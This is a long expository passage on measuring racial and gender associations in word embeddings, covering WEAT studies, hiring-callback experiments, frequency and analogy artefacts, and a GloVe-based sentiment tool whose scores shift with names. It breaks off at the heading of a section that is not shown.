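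The scales also differ. The WEAT's effect size can't exceed 2, while the one for people has no upper limit. Psychologists set their threshold of 0.8 for a large effect with studies of people in mind, and it has no clear meaning for a comparison of 64 words. For career and family, the test of about 39,000 people gave a d of 0.72 and the WEAT, using 16 names, gave 1.81, but this doesn't mean that web text is two and a half times as sexist as the people who took the test. The two kinds of study can agree on the direction of an association, and both can provide evidence that it is unlikely to be an accident.

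### The experiments with fictitious job applicants

Two of the ten tests have no figure for people because the names they use come from a study of employers' behavior. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers between July 2001 and May 2002. The jobs were in sales, office administration, clerical work and customer service.

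The economists altered real résumés from job websites so that they no longer described real people. They usually sent four to each employer, two of higher quality and two of lower quality. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among African Americans. Because they assigned the names at random, any consistent difference in employers' responses had to come from the names.

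They used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to choose first names that were much more common in one group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. "Maurice" and "Jerome" failed this check because many people did not think of them as African-American names, although both were distinctively African-American in the birth records.

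Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with White names (about one in 10) and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names (about one in 15). A White name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight more years of work experience did.

A better résumé also helped applicants with White names more than those with African-American names. It raised the callback rate for White names from 8.5% to 10.8%, while the rate for African-American names rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Most employers called no one back. Among the rest, 111 favoured the White applicants, 46 favoured the African-American applicants and 63 treated the two groups equally.

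Bertrand and Mullainathan list several limits of their experiment. They counted callbacks, and could not know who would have been offered a job or at what wage. Some employers may not have noticed the names. The result applies to people with distinctive names, which many African Americans do not have. Employers may also have taken the names as a sign of social class. To check this, the economists looked up how much education the mothers of children with each name typically had, and found little connection with the callback rates.

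Nearly twenty years later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger version. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest companies in the United States, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They reused the earlier experiment's first names and added ten more for each combination of race and sex from North Carolina speeding-ticket records.

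| | Boston and Chicago, 2001–2002 | 108 large companies, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| response to White names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| response to Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| gap in percentage points | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| gap relative to the Black rate | 50% | 9% |

The relative gap is much smaller in the second study, mainly because these companies contacted far more applicants of every kind. A gap of 2.1 points added to the earlier rate of 6.45% would have been a 33% advantage. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may also discriminate less than others. They cite an analysis of recent American experiments in which White applicants typically received 36% more callbacks.

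The larger study also made it possible to compare companies. The fifth of companies with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, and about one company in a list of that length should be a false positive. The gaps varied little with the outside software that ran the companies' hiring websites, so automatic screening probably does not explain the differences between companies.

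Caliskan and colleagues connected their work to the first of these experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan had argued in a later article that implicit bias helps explain the callbacks, and the same names lie further from pleasant words, which fits that explanation. This evidence is indirect, because the people who wrote the web text were not the employers in Boston and Chicago, and nobody measured what those employers associated with the names. The vectors show that written English contained an association that could have influenced someone reading a résumé.

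If employers in the larger experiment had reacted to the pleasantness of each name, applicants with some Black names should have been contacted more often than those with others. Kline and colleagues calculated a separate contact rate for every first name and found no clear differences among names of the same race and sex, though they could have missed small ones. It seems that employers mostly used the name to guess the applicant's race and reacted to that. If so, the WEAT's average over a group of names matches employers' behaviour more closely than any single name's score would.

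### Other vectors and other word lists

To check that their results weren't peculiar to one set of vectors, Caliskan and colleagues repeated all ten tests on word2vec vectors that Google had trained on about 100 billion words of news. Nine of the ten effects were statistically significant. The exception was the effect for young and old people's names, which was close to zero (−0.08). The effect for the IAT names fell from 1.41 to 0.58. Caliskan and colleagues attributed the weaker results for names to the smaller body of text, in which less common names appear too rarely for reliable counts.

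Lauscher and Glavaš tested this more systematically in *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019). They trained several methods on the same text and one method on several texts. The table gives the effect sizes for the three tests that compare European-American with African-American names. The first two rows are from the 2017 study, and the other four are from Lauscher and Glavaš.

| vectors | IAT names | hiring names, 25-word lists | hiring names, 8-word lists |
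|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| GloVe, tweets | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| word2vec, Wikipedia | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.36 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.18 |

None of the negative values is statistically significant. With GloVe, the association appeared in every kind of text and was no stronger in tweets than in Wikipedia. With word2vec and fastText, it did not appear in Wikipedia. African-American names are therefore further from pleasant words in GloVe and the Google News vectors, both of which were popular downloads, but not in word embeddings in general.

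It is unclear why the methods disagree. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText may be less likely to pick up such associations because it uses the letters inside a word as well as the word's neighbours. That can't be the whole explanation, because word2vec ignores the letters and gave the same null result. A shortage of text can't fully explain it either, since all three methods learned from the same Wikipedia text. The name tests that failed all involve less common names, including those of old people. The test of career and family, which uses common names like "John" and "Lisa", gave between 1.75 and 1.83 for all three methods. This suggests that the methods differ in how they handle rare words, but nobody in these studies tested that directly.

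The choice of attribute words could also have skewed the original result, since the pleasant and unpleasant lists had only 8 or 25 words each. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, replaced them with much longer lists of positive and negative emotion words from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a dictionary that psychologists use to analyse text. They took GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news agency reports, averaged the vectors for each list, and measured how close each name was to the two averages.

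Both groups of names were closer to positive emotions than to negative ones, but the European-American names were more so. This matches the toy example in which every score is above zero and d is still large. The common description of the finding, that the vectors treat African-American names as unpleasant, is therefore wrong.

Sutton and colleagues also changed the target words for career and family. With the original 16 names, they found the same split. With a much larger set of names from a baby-name website, the male and female names barely differed. The effect of 1.81, the largest in the 2017 study, may therefore depend a good deal on which 16 names the psychologists picked. Sutton and colleagues did not run a similar check with a longer list of African-American names.

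Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) adapted the ten tests for language models in *RPAM*. They gave three models the start of a sentence saying that a name is associated with something, and recorded the probability that each pleasant or unpleasant word would come next. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and used them instead of cosines. All ten associations appeared in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and in two versions of Mistral-7B, a larger model. The researchers had adjusted the sentence's wording by comparing GPT-2's results with human associations, so the Mistral results are more independent confirmation.

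### Other languages

Researchers have translated the WEAT into dozens of languages, but the translations usually omit the tests that compare European-American and African-American names. Lauscher and Glavaš produced versions in German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish, and had to drop these tests because most of the American names had no vectors in the other languages. *AraWEAT* (2020), an Arabic version, leaves out every test that relies on names. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) covers 24 languages with six of the ten tests, none of which compares names by race.

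A translated version of the test would need names that people in each country associate with a local minority. Keeping the original names would not work even if there were vectors for all of them, because a reader in Zagreb does not have the same associations with "Jamel" as a reader in Chicago.

The tests that do translate give mixed results. In fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia, Lauscher and Glavaš found that flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were in all seven languages, including English, with effect sizes from 1.21 to 1.67. Male names were also more closely associated with career, and female names with family, in all seven (1.59 to 1.87). The link between men and mathematics was significant in English, Spanish and Italian, but not in German, Croatian or Russian. In Turkish it was reversed (−0.88), even though Turkish science words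 were much closer to male words than arts words were (1.72).

Some of this variation may come from the translation. The Dutch word "zij" means both "she" and "they", so Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis had to leave it out of their list of female words. In languages with grammatical gender, a word for a job or a friend has a male and a female form, and a translator who picks only one can create an association that was not there, so Lauscher and Glavaš included both. Most of the lists have only eight words, so a few such decisions could change the result.

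## Do the associations reflect prejudice, facts about the world or flaws in the test?

A high score on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) could have several causes. Writers may think less of one group than another and show it in the words they choose. They may be describing the world accurately, as when most of the nurses they mention are women. Or the score may reflect something unrelated to what anyone wrote about the group, such as how rare the words are.

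If the scores reflect facts, they should match official statistics. If they reflect prejudice, they should be higher in text from places and periods with more prejudice. If they come from flaws in the test, they should change with things that ought not to matter, such as a word's frequency or the choice between two near-synonyms. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the mix differs between jobs and names.

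### Jobs, names and official statistics

The evidence for facts comes mainly from a second test in the 2017 paper. Caliskan and colleagues called it the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, and it gives each word a score of its own instead of comparing two groups of words:

s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together

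With female words as A and male words as B, a positive score means a job title lies closer to the female words. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each, based on American employment figures for 2015. The share of women therefore accounts for about 81% of the variation in the scores. For first names used by both men and women, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census. Caliskan and colleagues suggest this correlation may be lower because the census was old.

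Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, found a looser match in the Google News vectors. They averaged the vectors for female words, did the same for male words, and scored each job title by how much closer it was to one average than to the other. The share of women in a job accounted for 50% of the variation in scores. Jobs with similar numbers of men and women scored near zero, as they should if the vectors follow employment.

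Garg and colleagues also used online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. For the same set of jobs, these ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors, and employment figures for 45%. They then used employment to predict both the vector scores and the ratings, and the errors in the two predictions had a correlation of 0.81. When people thought of a job as more female than its workforce was, the vectors usually deviated from the employment figures in the same direction. In a preprint of the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put employment and ratings into a single regression, and only the ratings remained significant.

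Even for jobs, where the factual explanation is strongest, the vectors match what people believe about an occupation more closely than they match who works in it. The correlation with employment is so high because most of those beliefs are roughly accurate.

### Two centuries of text

If the associations reflect facts about the world, they should change when those facts change. Garg and colleagues used separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on American historical text. In every decade, job titles were closer to male words on average, but the gap narrowed steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered those jobs. A given score also corresponded to about the same share of women in any decade. Within a single decade, though, employment explained as little as 12% of the variation in scores. Jobs with equal numbers of men and women were also closer to the male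 words in every decade, which employment cannot explain.

Garg and colleagues couldn't check adjectives against employment figures, so they used surveys instead. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, psychologists asked Princeton students which traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. The students' answers about Chinese people explained 15% of the variation in how close each trait was to Chinese surnames in the vectors of that time. Changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 explained 47% of the changes in this closeness, although this second comparison covers only a few traits.

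The adjectives closest to Asian surnames, relative to White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. A change in Asian people themselves can't explain this shift. The vectors reflect what writers said about them, which changed as attitudes did.

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, studied word vectors trained on 850 billion words of English-language books dating back to 1800. For each of 14 groups, they found the traits closest to that group relative to a comparison group, such as Black people relative to White people. At least half of the top traits typically changed from one decade to the next. The average pleasantness of the top traits changed much less, with no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. "Lonely" and "lifeless"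 were among the top ten traits for Black people in 1800, and "untidy" and "sluggish" in 1950. On a pleasantness scale from -4 to 4, the top traits for Black people averaged -1.18 over the whole period, and those for White people 0.65.

The Princeton surveys seem to contradict this stability. In 1933, 75% of the students chose "lazy" as a trait of Black Americans, but only 11% did by the 2000s. Charlesworth and colleagues think people became reluctant to state such views, while books still revealed them indirectly. This may partly explain the difference, but books also describe prejudice that their authors reject. "Slave" was among the words most associated with Black people, and a history book that condemns slavery strengthens that link as much as one that defends it.

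### Pleasantness has no census

No official statistic records how pleasant people called Jamel are, so a factual explanation of the name result needs some other fact that would lead accurate writers to put unpleasant words near these names. Poverty, imprisonment and violent crime are the obvious candidates. The effect stayed large without "jail" and "poverty" in the unpleasant list, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. Crime reports could still link the names to words such as "agony" and "awful" through second-order similarity.

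Even accurate reporting can produce a stereotype. Garg and colleagues found that in word vectors for each year of the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005, words for Islam were closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were. The gap widened after the World Trade Center bombing in 1993 and again after September 11, 2001. The newspaper was right to report the attacks, but the vectors link terrorism to words such as "mosque", which concern every Muslim.

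Comparing two words for the same people is one way to rule out facts about them as the explanation. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* does this with yearly word2vec models of the *New York Times*. In 2015, the words nearest to "gay" included "interracial", "sex" and "couples", while those nearest to "homosexual" included "premarital", "sexual" and "bestiality". Facts about gay people can't explain the difference, so it must come from who uses each word and in what kind of argument. Some of it may come from reporters quoting opponents of gay rights.

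### Do the scores follow measured prejudice?

At the level of a whole culture, vectors and Implicit Association Tests (IATs) agree fairly well. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes how Kurdi and colleagues examined 20 groups, including unemployed people, professionals, Muslims and Christians, in vectors trained on 600 billion words of online text. They measured how closely each group was associated with warmth (friendly rather than unfriendly words) and competence (smart rather than dumb words). In both the vectors and IATs, groups associated with warmth also tended to be associated with competence, contrary to an influential theory that groups seen as warm tend not to be seen as competent.

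It is harder to say whether this shows prejudice among the writers. In *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019), Wang, Xue and Anthony Greenwald, one of the creators of the IAT, tried to separate what people say about a group from what they reveal indirectly. They took 99 million sentences from English Wikipedia and 100 million from Twitter, selected those that contained a pleasant or unpleasant word and either a group's name or a typical first name, and scored them with a sentiment tool. The scores favoured African Americans when the sentences contained group names, but European Americans when they contained first names.

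Wang and colleagues conclude that the WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias. Their result resembles the gap between people's stated attitudes and their IAT scores, but a sentiment tool may give sentences lower scores because of the names in them. A sentence about one person called Jamel may also simply report what happened to him, so calling its sentiment "implicit bias" is a strong assumption.

Comparisons between groups of writers would be better evidence. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applies the gender tests to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to other web text in 75. The associations vary with wealth and individualism, which suggests that the scores are not just noise, but a country's wealth is not a measure of its people's prejudice.

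Van Loon and colleagues ran a more direct test on race. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and asked whether areas with a stronger association between Black names and unpleasant words also had higher measured levels of prejudice. Few areas had enough tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so the researchers trained a shared word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued its training on 500,000 tweets from one area at a time. They did this five times for each area and averaged the WEAT scores.

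The table shows how strongly those scores were related to five other measures, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| measure in each area | no controls | controlling for Black share of population | controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| average IAT score | 0.23* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| stated warmth towards White over Black people | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
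| racial resentment in surveys | −0.19* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The minus signs in the first column mean that areas with more racial resentment and more segregation had lower anti-Black scores in their tweets, which does not support the prejudice reading. None of the relationships in the last column is significant.

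### Rare names

Van Loon and colleagues attribute these results to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, so rare words tend to end up near unpleasant ones. Where few Black people live, tweets rarely mention Black names, and the WEAT score rises even if nobody has written anything hostile. The Black share of an area's population explained over half of the variation in the proportion of names that were Black.

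This is a serious result, but it has limits. With 214 areas, a relationship can lose statistical significance without disappearing, and the figure for segregation was -0.12 under both controls. Controlling for how often people mention Black names could also remove a real effect, if prejudice or segregation is one reason people in an area seldom mention those names. Finally, the study explains differences between areas in one word2vec model, so it does not show that frequency produced the original effect in GloVe.

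*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) offers cleaner evidence that word frequency alone can create an association. The study shuffled all the words of a text before training. This kept each word's frequency but removed its meaningful neighbours, so any pattern left in the vectors had to be an artefact. Gender scores still depended on frequency. In ordinary text, both word2vec and GloVe tended to place frequent words on the male side, and GloVe also placed rare words on the female side. A measure that used pointwise mutual information (PMI) directly, without vectors, did not vary with frequency in this way.

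The difference between word2vec and GloVe may help explain why Lauscher and Glavaš found the name effect on Wikipedia only with GloVe. If GloVe handles rare words differently, rare names could look unpleasant in its vectors but not in word2vec's. This is only a possibility, because the shuffling experiment concerned gender, not pleasantness.

The best reply to the frequency explanation is an association that appears even when the groups' names are equally common. *A historical evaluation of the disease avoidance theory of xenophobia* reports one. In historical text, names for native groups were closer to words of disgust than names for non-native groups were (effect size 1.66), even though the names had statistically similar frequencies. Frequency therefore cannot account for every association of this kind. None of these studies ran the same check on first names by repeating the original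 test with African-American and European-American names matched for frequency.

### Age and social class

A first name also suggests when a person was born and what sort of family they come from. The 2017 test of young and old people's names showed that age alone can change a name's score. If one list had contained mostly older names, age could have accounted for some of the racial difference. Age is unlikely to explain the result for the names from the hiring experiment, because both lists came from birth certificates of the same years.

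Class is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Of the 14 groups that Charlesworth and colleagues studied in books, poor people were associated with the most negative traits, which averaged -1.85, compared with 1.45 for rich people. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans showed that class forms a direction in the vector space. They subtracted the vectors of words like "poor" from those of words like "rich", measured where other words fell along the resulting line, and found that the positions matched survey answers. If African-American names fall towards the poor end of such a line, their distance from pleasant words may partly reflect contempt for poverty.

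Researchers could test this by comparing African-American names with European-American names that are common in poorer families. None of the ten tests from 2017 included this comparison. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked mothers' education, but their study concerned employers, not web text. Class may also not be a separate explanation from racial stereotype, because if writers link Black names with poverty regardless of the people they are describing, that link is part of the stereotype.

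### How the choice of words can decide the result

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that the WEAT's formula systematically overestimates bias. Part of their case concerns the division by vector length in cosine similarity. Suppose "door" has exactly the same association with "masculine" as with "feminine" in the text, and training reproduces this perfectly, so that the dot product is 6 for both. If the lengths of the vectors are 4 for "door", 2 for "masculine" and 3 for "feminine", the cosines are:

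- "door" and "masculine": 6 / (4 × 2) = 0.75
- "door" and "feminine": 6 / (4 × 3) = 0.50

A vector's length depends on how often the word appears, so a neutral word such as "door" gets equal scores only if the two attribute words are equally common. Otherwise, the test could place "door" on the male side even though the text does not. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" are close to equally common, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

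Unequal attribute words matter less in the WEAT's comparison of two groups than they do for a single word, because shifting every name's score by the same amount leaves the effect size unchanged. They distort the result if they shift one group's scores more than the other's, which could happen if the names differ in frequency.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed how easily someone could rig the test with very short lists. With "masculine" and "feminine" as the only attribute words, "door" scored as more male than "curtain", with the maximum effect size of 2. With "man" and "woman" instead, "door" scored as more female than "curtain", again with an effect size of 2. When each group has only one word, nothing varies within the groups, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two scores.

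Both results had a p-value of 0, but this means very little because two words can be split in only two ways. The formula counts only splits that score higher than the real one, so p must be 0 or 0.5. With 32 names in each group and 25 attribute words in each list, neither trick works. The example is a good reason to distrust tests with tiny lists, but it barely weakens the main result about names.

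Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem with lengths by measuring a word's position along the line between two words such as "man" and "woman", without dividing by the lengths of the attribute vectors. This also let them compare word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia with the text itself. Training did not increase the average gender association of 200 neutral words, such as "ballpark". For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average strength rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047. "Doctor", usually given as an example of a male-associated word, was slightly on the female side in both.

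Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order similarity. It makes the vectors exaggerate how often Wikipedia mentions nurses together with women, which is a flaw for someone trying to measure that frequency, but not for someone trying to find out what a product built on the vectors will contain, because the product will contain the exaggeration too.

Besides the longer dictionary lists of Sutton and colleagues, researchers have found other ways to rely less on hand-picked words. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) has a program generate the tests, using names from American Social Security records and clusters of related words that it finds in the vectors. Online workers judged that the associations the program found largely agreed with human stereotypes. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses a bootstrap,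 which recalculates a score many times with random selections from the word lists. A score that changes a lot between selections depends on a few particular words.

### Analogies that forbid the unbiased answer

The best-known examples of bias in embeddings are analogies, such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". To complete "a is to b as c is to ?", the usual program looks for the word d that makes this as large as possible:

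cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out a rule in the code that many users did not know about. The program may not return any of the three words in the question, so it cannot answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor. Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and ran the same questions on the Google News vectors.

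| question | answer with the rule | answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The new answers do not show that the vectors are unbiased either. On a standard set of analogies with known answers, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 without the rule, mostly because the program repeated a word from the question. For example, it would complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is usually too small to make any word other than the starting word the closest match, whether or not there is a stereotype.

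Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose paper made the homemaker analogy famous, mostly used a different formula that searches for whole pairs of words. It leaves the researcher fewer choices, but its settings can still change the answer. For "man is to doctor as woman is to", Nissim and colleagues got "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" or "doctors", depending on how many words they let the program consider and how close together the pair had to be. Bolukbasi and colleagues considered only the 50,000 most common words, which excluded "gynecologist", at number 51,839. They also asked online workers which of the resulting analogies were stereotypes, but the instructions gave doctor and nurse as an example of a stereotype.

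People can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined three versions of a paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious analogies. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed the question, asking what belongs with "black" if "criminal" belongs with "caucasian", and still found an answer that seemed to show prejudice against Black people. When Nissim and colleagues repeated the search from the third version, one of the reported words ranked, on average, 7,172nd on the program's list of answers.

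Nissim and colleagues still think that embeddings contain human biases and cite the WEAT study as evidence. The WEAT does not exclude any answers, and it reports an average over fixed word lists whatever the result. Their criticism therefore rules out some famous examples as evidence but does not affect the findings about names or occupations.

### What survives

The newest challenge is that cosine similarity works best when vectors spread out evenly in all directions, but in many models they bunch together. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found that two random vectors from GPT-2 have an average cosine of 0.997, which leaves almost no room for differences in meaning. The average for GloVe was 0.192. They corrected each space by moving its centre to zero, then shrinking the directions in which the vectors varied most and stretching those in which they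 varied least.

Ono and colleagues ran the ten original tests on seven models, before and after the correction. More than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance, and effect sizes moved both up and down. In the models whose vectors were most bunched together, the corrected vectors also matched human judgments of word similarity better, which suggests that the correction is an improvement. The GloVe file they used was much smaller than the one from 2017, so this is not a retest of the original result. But the changes do mean that a single uncorrected score is weak evidence, especially for contextual models.

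A permutation test does not solve these problems. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024), in *The BIAS Detection Framework*, a toolkit from a European project on hiring software, concede that an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed, and present the permutation test as the safeguard. The test protects against a chance grouping of names. But if the names in one group are rarer, random splits will mix rare and common names, and the real split will stand out because of frequency. The p-value will be tiny, but it can't be used to identify the cause.

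Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, see this as a general fault in research with embeddings, and they list the 2017 study among their examples. Researchers calculate a cosine, they argue, and then rename it "bias" or "creativity" without checking that it measures any such thing. Suppose each vector has a part c for the quality of interest and a part z for everything else, such as topic or style. The cosine of two vectors is then:

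(c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (length of the first vector × length of the second)

If z is much larger than c, the result mostly reflects z. Li and colleagues want researchers to show that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, that it separates cases whose answer is already known, and that it does not just track an irrelevant property. Hodel and colleagues partly do this for their language model measure, which they also tried on human ratings of how similar 353 word pairs are and how pleasant 399 words are.

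The link between occupations and gender meets these standards well. It agrees with employment statistics and people's own ratings of stereotypes, and it appears in several sets of vectors. The WEAT also separates flowers from insects, as it should. The name result is weaker evidence of prejudice. It is in the same direction as the IAT result and appears with different lists of pleasant words, but nobody has shown how much of it would remain among names of equal frequency, age and class. A WEAT score from one city's tweets should not be treated as a measure of that city's racism.

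The name result still accurately describes the vectors. A program that uses the GloVe file will start with that association whether it came from hostile writers, crime reports or the rarity of the names.

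## How do these associations change the score a sentence gets?

In their 2016 preprint, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues described the simplest way that associations with names could affect a product. Suppose a sentiment tool scores each word by how close its vector is to those of some positive and negative words, then adds up the scores. Replacing one actor's name with another in a film review then changes the review's score by the difference between the two names' scores. European-American names are closer to pleasant words in GloVe, so reviews that mention them will score higher on average.

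The argument holds only on average, because the two groups of names overlap and some individual swaps would move the score the other way. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues called their imaginary tool a straw man. Most real tools learn from examples how much weight to give each feature of a text, and they could in principle learn to ignore names.

### Building a sentiment tool from GloVe

Robyn Speer, a developer of the knowledge database ConceptNet, built a working tool of this kind in July 2017 and published the code in a ConceptNet tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Speer aimed to do what a typical developer would do at every step.

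Speer downloaded a GloVe file with vectors for 1.9 million words, and a well-known list of positive and negative words compiled by the computer scientists Minqing Hu and Bing Liu. Speer set aside a tenth of the listed words for testing and used the rest to train a logistic classifier. This is a simple program that multiplies each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector by a weight and adds up the results:

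score = w · x + b = log (probability of positive / probability of negative)

Here x is the word's vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A score of 0 means the classifier assigns equal probabilities to positive and negative, and a score of 2.2 means it assigns positive about nine times the probability of negative. It classified 95% of the test words correctly. "Easygoing" scored 8.7, for example, and "totalitarian" scored −10.9.

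To score a sentence, the tool averages the scores of all its words, including words like "my" and "is".

| sentence | score |
|---|---|
| this example is pretty cool | 3.89 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |
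| meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |

The sentences about names have four words each and differ only in the last word. The gap of 2.70 between the average scores of the "Emily" and "Shaniqua" sentences therefore means that the names' own scores are 4 × 2.70 = 10.8 apart, about the distance between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0). In a 20-word review, the same swap would move the average by only 0.54, so changing a name affects the score more in short texts.

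A developer who checked only accuracy on the listed words would miss this problem. Speer first noticed it in restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants kept getting lower scores for no good reason.

The classifier was first trained without neutral words, so it had to treat every word as good or bad. This doesn't seem to explain the results, because Speer got much the same ones after adding 800 neutral words to the training examples. Counting only the listed words would avoid the problem, but the tool would then miss every other opinion word. Speer also suggests that a person could look through the scores and set those for names to zero. This takes more work, but it makes someone look at what the tool is doing.

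### Comparing four groups of names

A few striking names prove little, so the ConceptNet tutorial also scores 153 names from four groups: White, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. The first two lists come from the study by Caliskan and colleagues. Speer compared the groups with an F-value, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them:

F = (share of variation between groups / 3) / (share within groups / 149)

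With GloVe, a name's group accounted for 20.8% of the variation in scores, so F is (0.208 / 3) / (0.792 / 149), or about 13.0. The 3 is the number of groups minus one, and the 149 is the number of names minus the number of groups. If the groups differed only by chance, F would usually be close to 1, and a value of 13.0 or higher would occur less than once in seven million tries.

Nearly 80% of the variation in scores was between names in the same group. "Megan" scored 2.16 and "Hank" 0.39, though both are on the White list. "Mohammed" scored higher than "Hank", at 0.83. A name could therefore raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to ethnicity, which is also a fault in a sentiment tool.

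Speer then repeated the procedure with word2vec vectors trained on Google News and with vectors from ConceptNet Numberbatch. Numberbatch is Speer's own project and includes a step that removes some stereotyped associations.

| vectors | accuracy on test words | F-value |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

With Numberbatch, the groups overlapped much more, but a difference remained that chance would produce only about once in 85 tries. Speer said the problem was much smaller but not solved.

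The tutorial also concludes that there is "no trade-off" between accuracy and fairness. The table supports this in practice, because a developer in 2017 could have switched to Numberbatch and improved on both. But it does not show that removing the stereotypes raised the accuracy. Numberbatch combines vectors such as GloVe and word2vec with facts from the ConceptNet database, and this extra information could explain the improvement by itself. The test words also varied somewhat, because each set of vectors has a different vocabulary and the code drops any listed word that has no vector. A fair test would compare Numberbatch with an otherwise identical version without the debiasing step, but the tutorial does not make this comparison.

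The F-value, like the effect size of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), measures how well the groups separate, not how many points a name adds to a sentence.

### Nationalities and religions

Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned Speer's approach into a general measure. They used the same list of positive and negative words and the same type of classifier, but applied it to words for nationalities and religions. Their measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, has three steps:

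- find the probability that the classifier assigns to each term being negative
- divide each probability by the total, so that the shares add up to 1
- calculate how far the shares are from being equal

The last step uses a standard formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If there are t terms and pᵢ is the share of term i, the result is:

RNSB = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ × t)

Suppose four nationalities have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total, 0.8, gives shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. With natural logarithms, the result is 0.347 + 0 − 0.087 − 0.087, or about 0.17. If all four shares were equal, the result would be 0.

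| terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| nationalities | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| religions | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Numberbatch did best again, but GloVe did clearly worse than word2vec here, though it had done slightly better on names. A good result for one kind of word therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for another. The measure also depends only on shares, so a classifier that gave all four nationalities a 90% chance of being negative would get a perfect 0, as would one that gave them all 1%.

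### A hidden test for 219 systems

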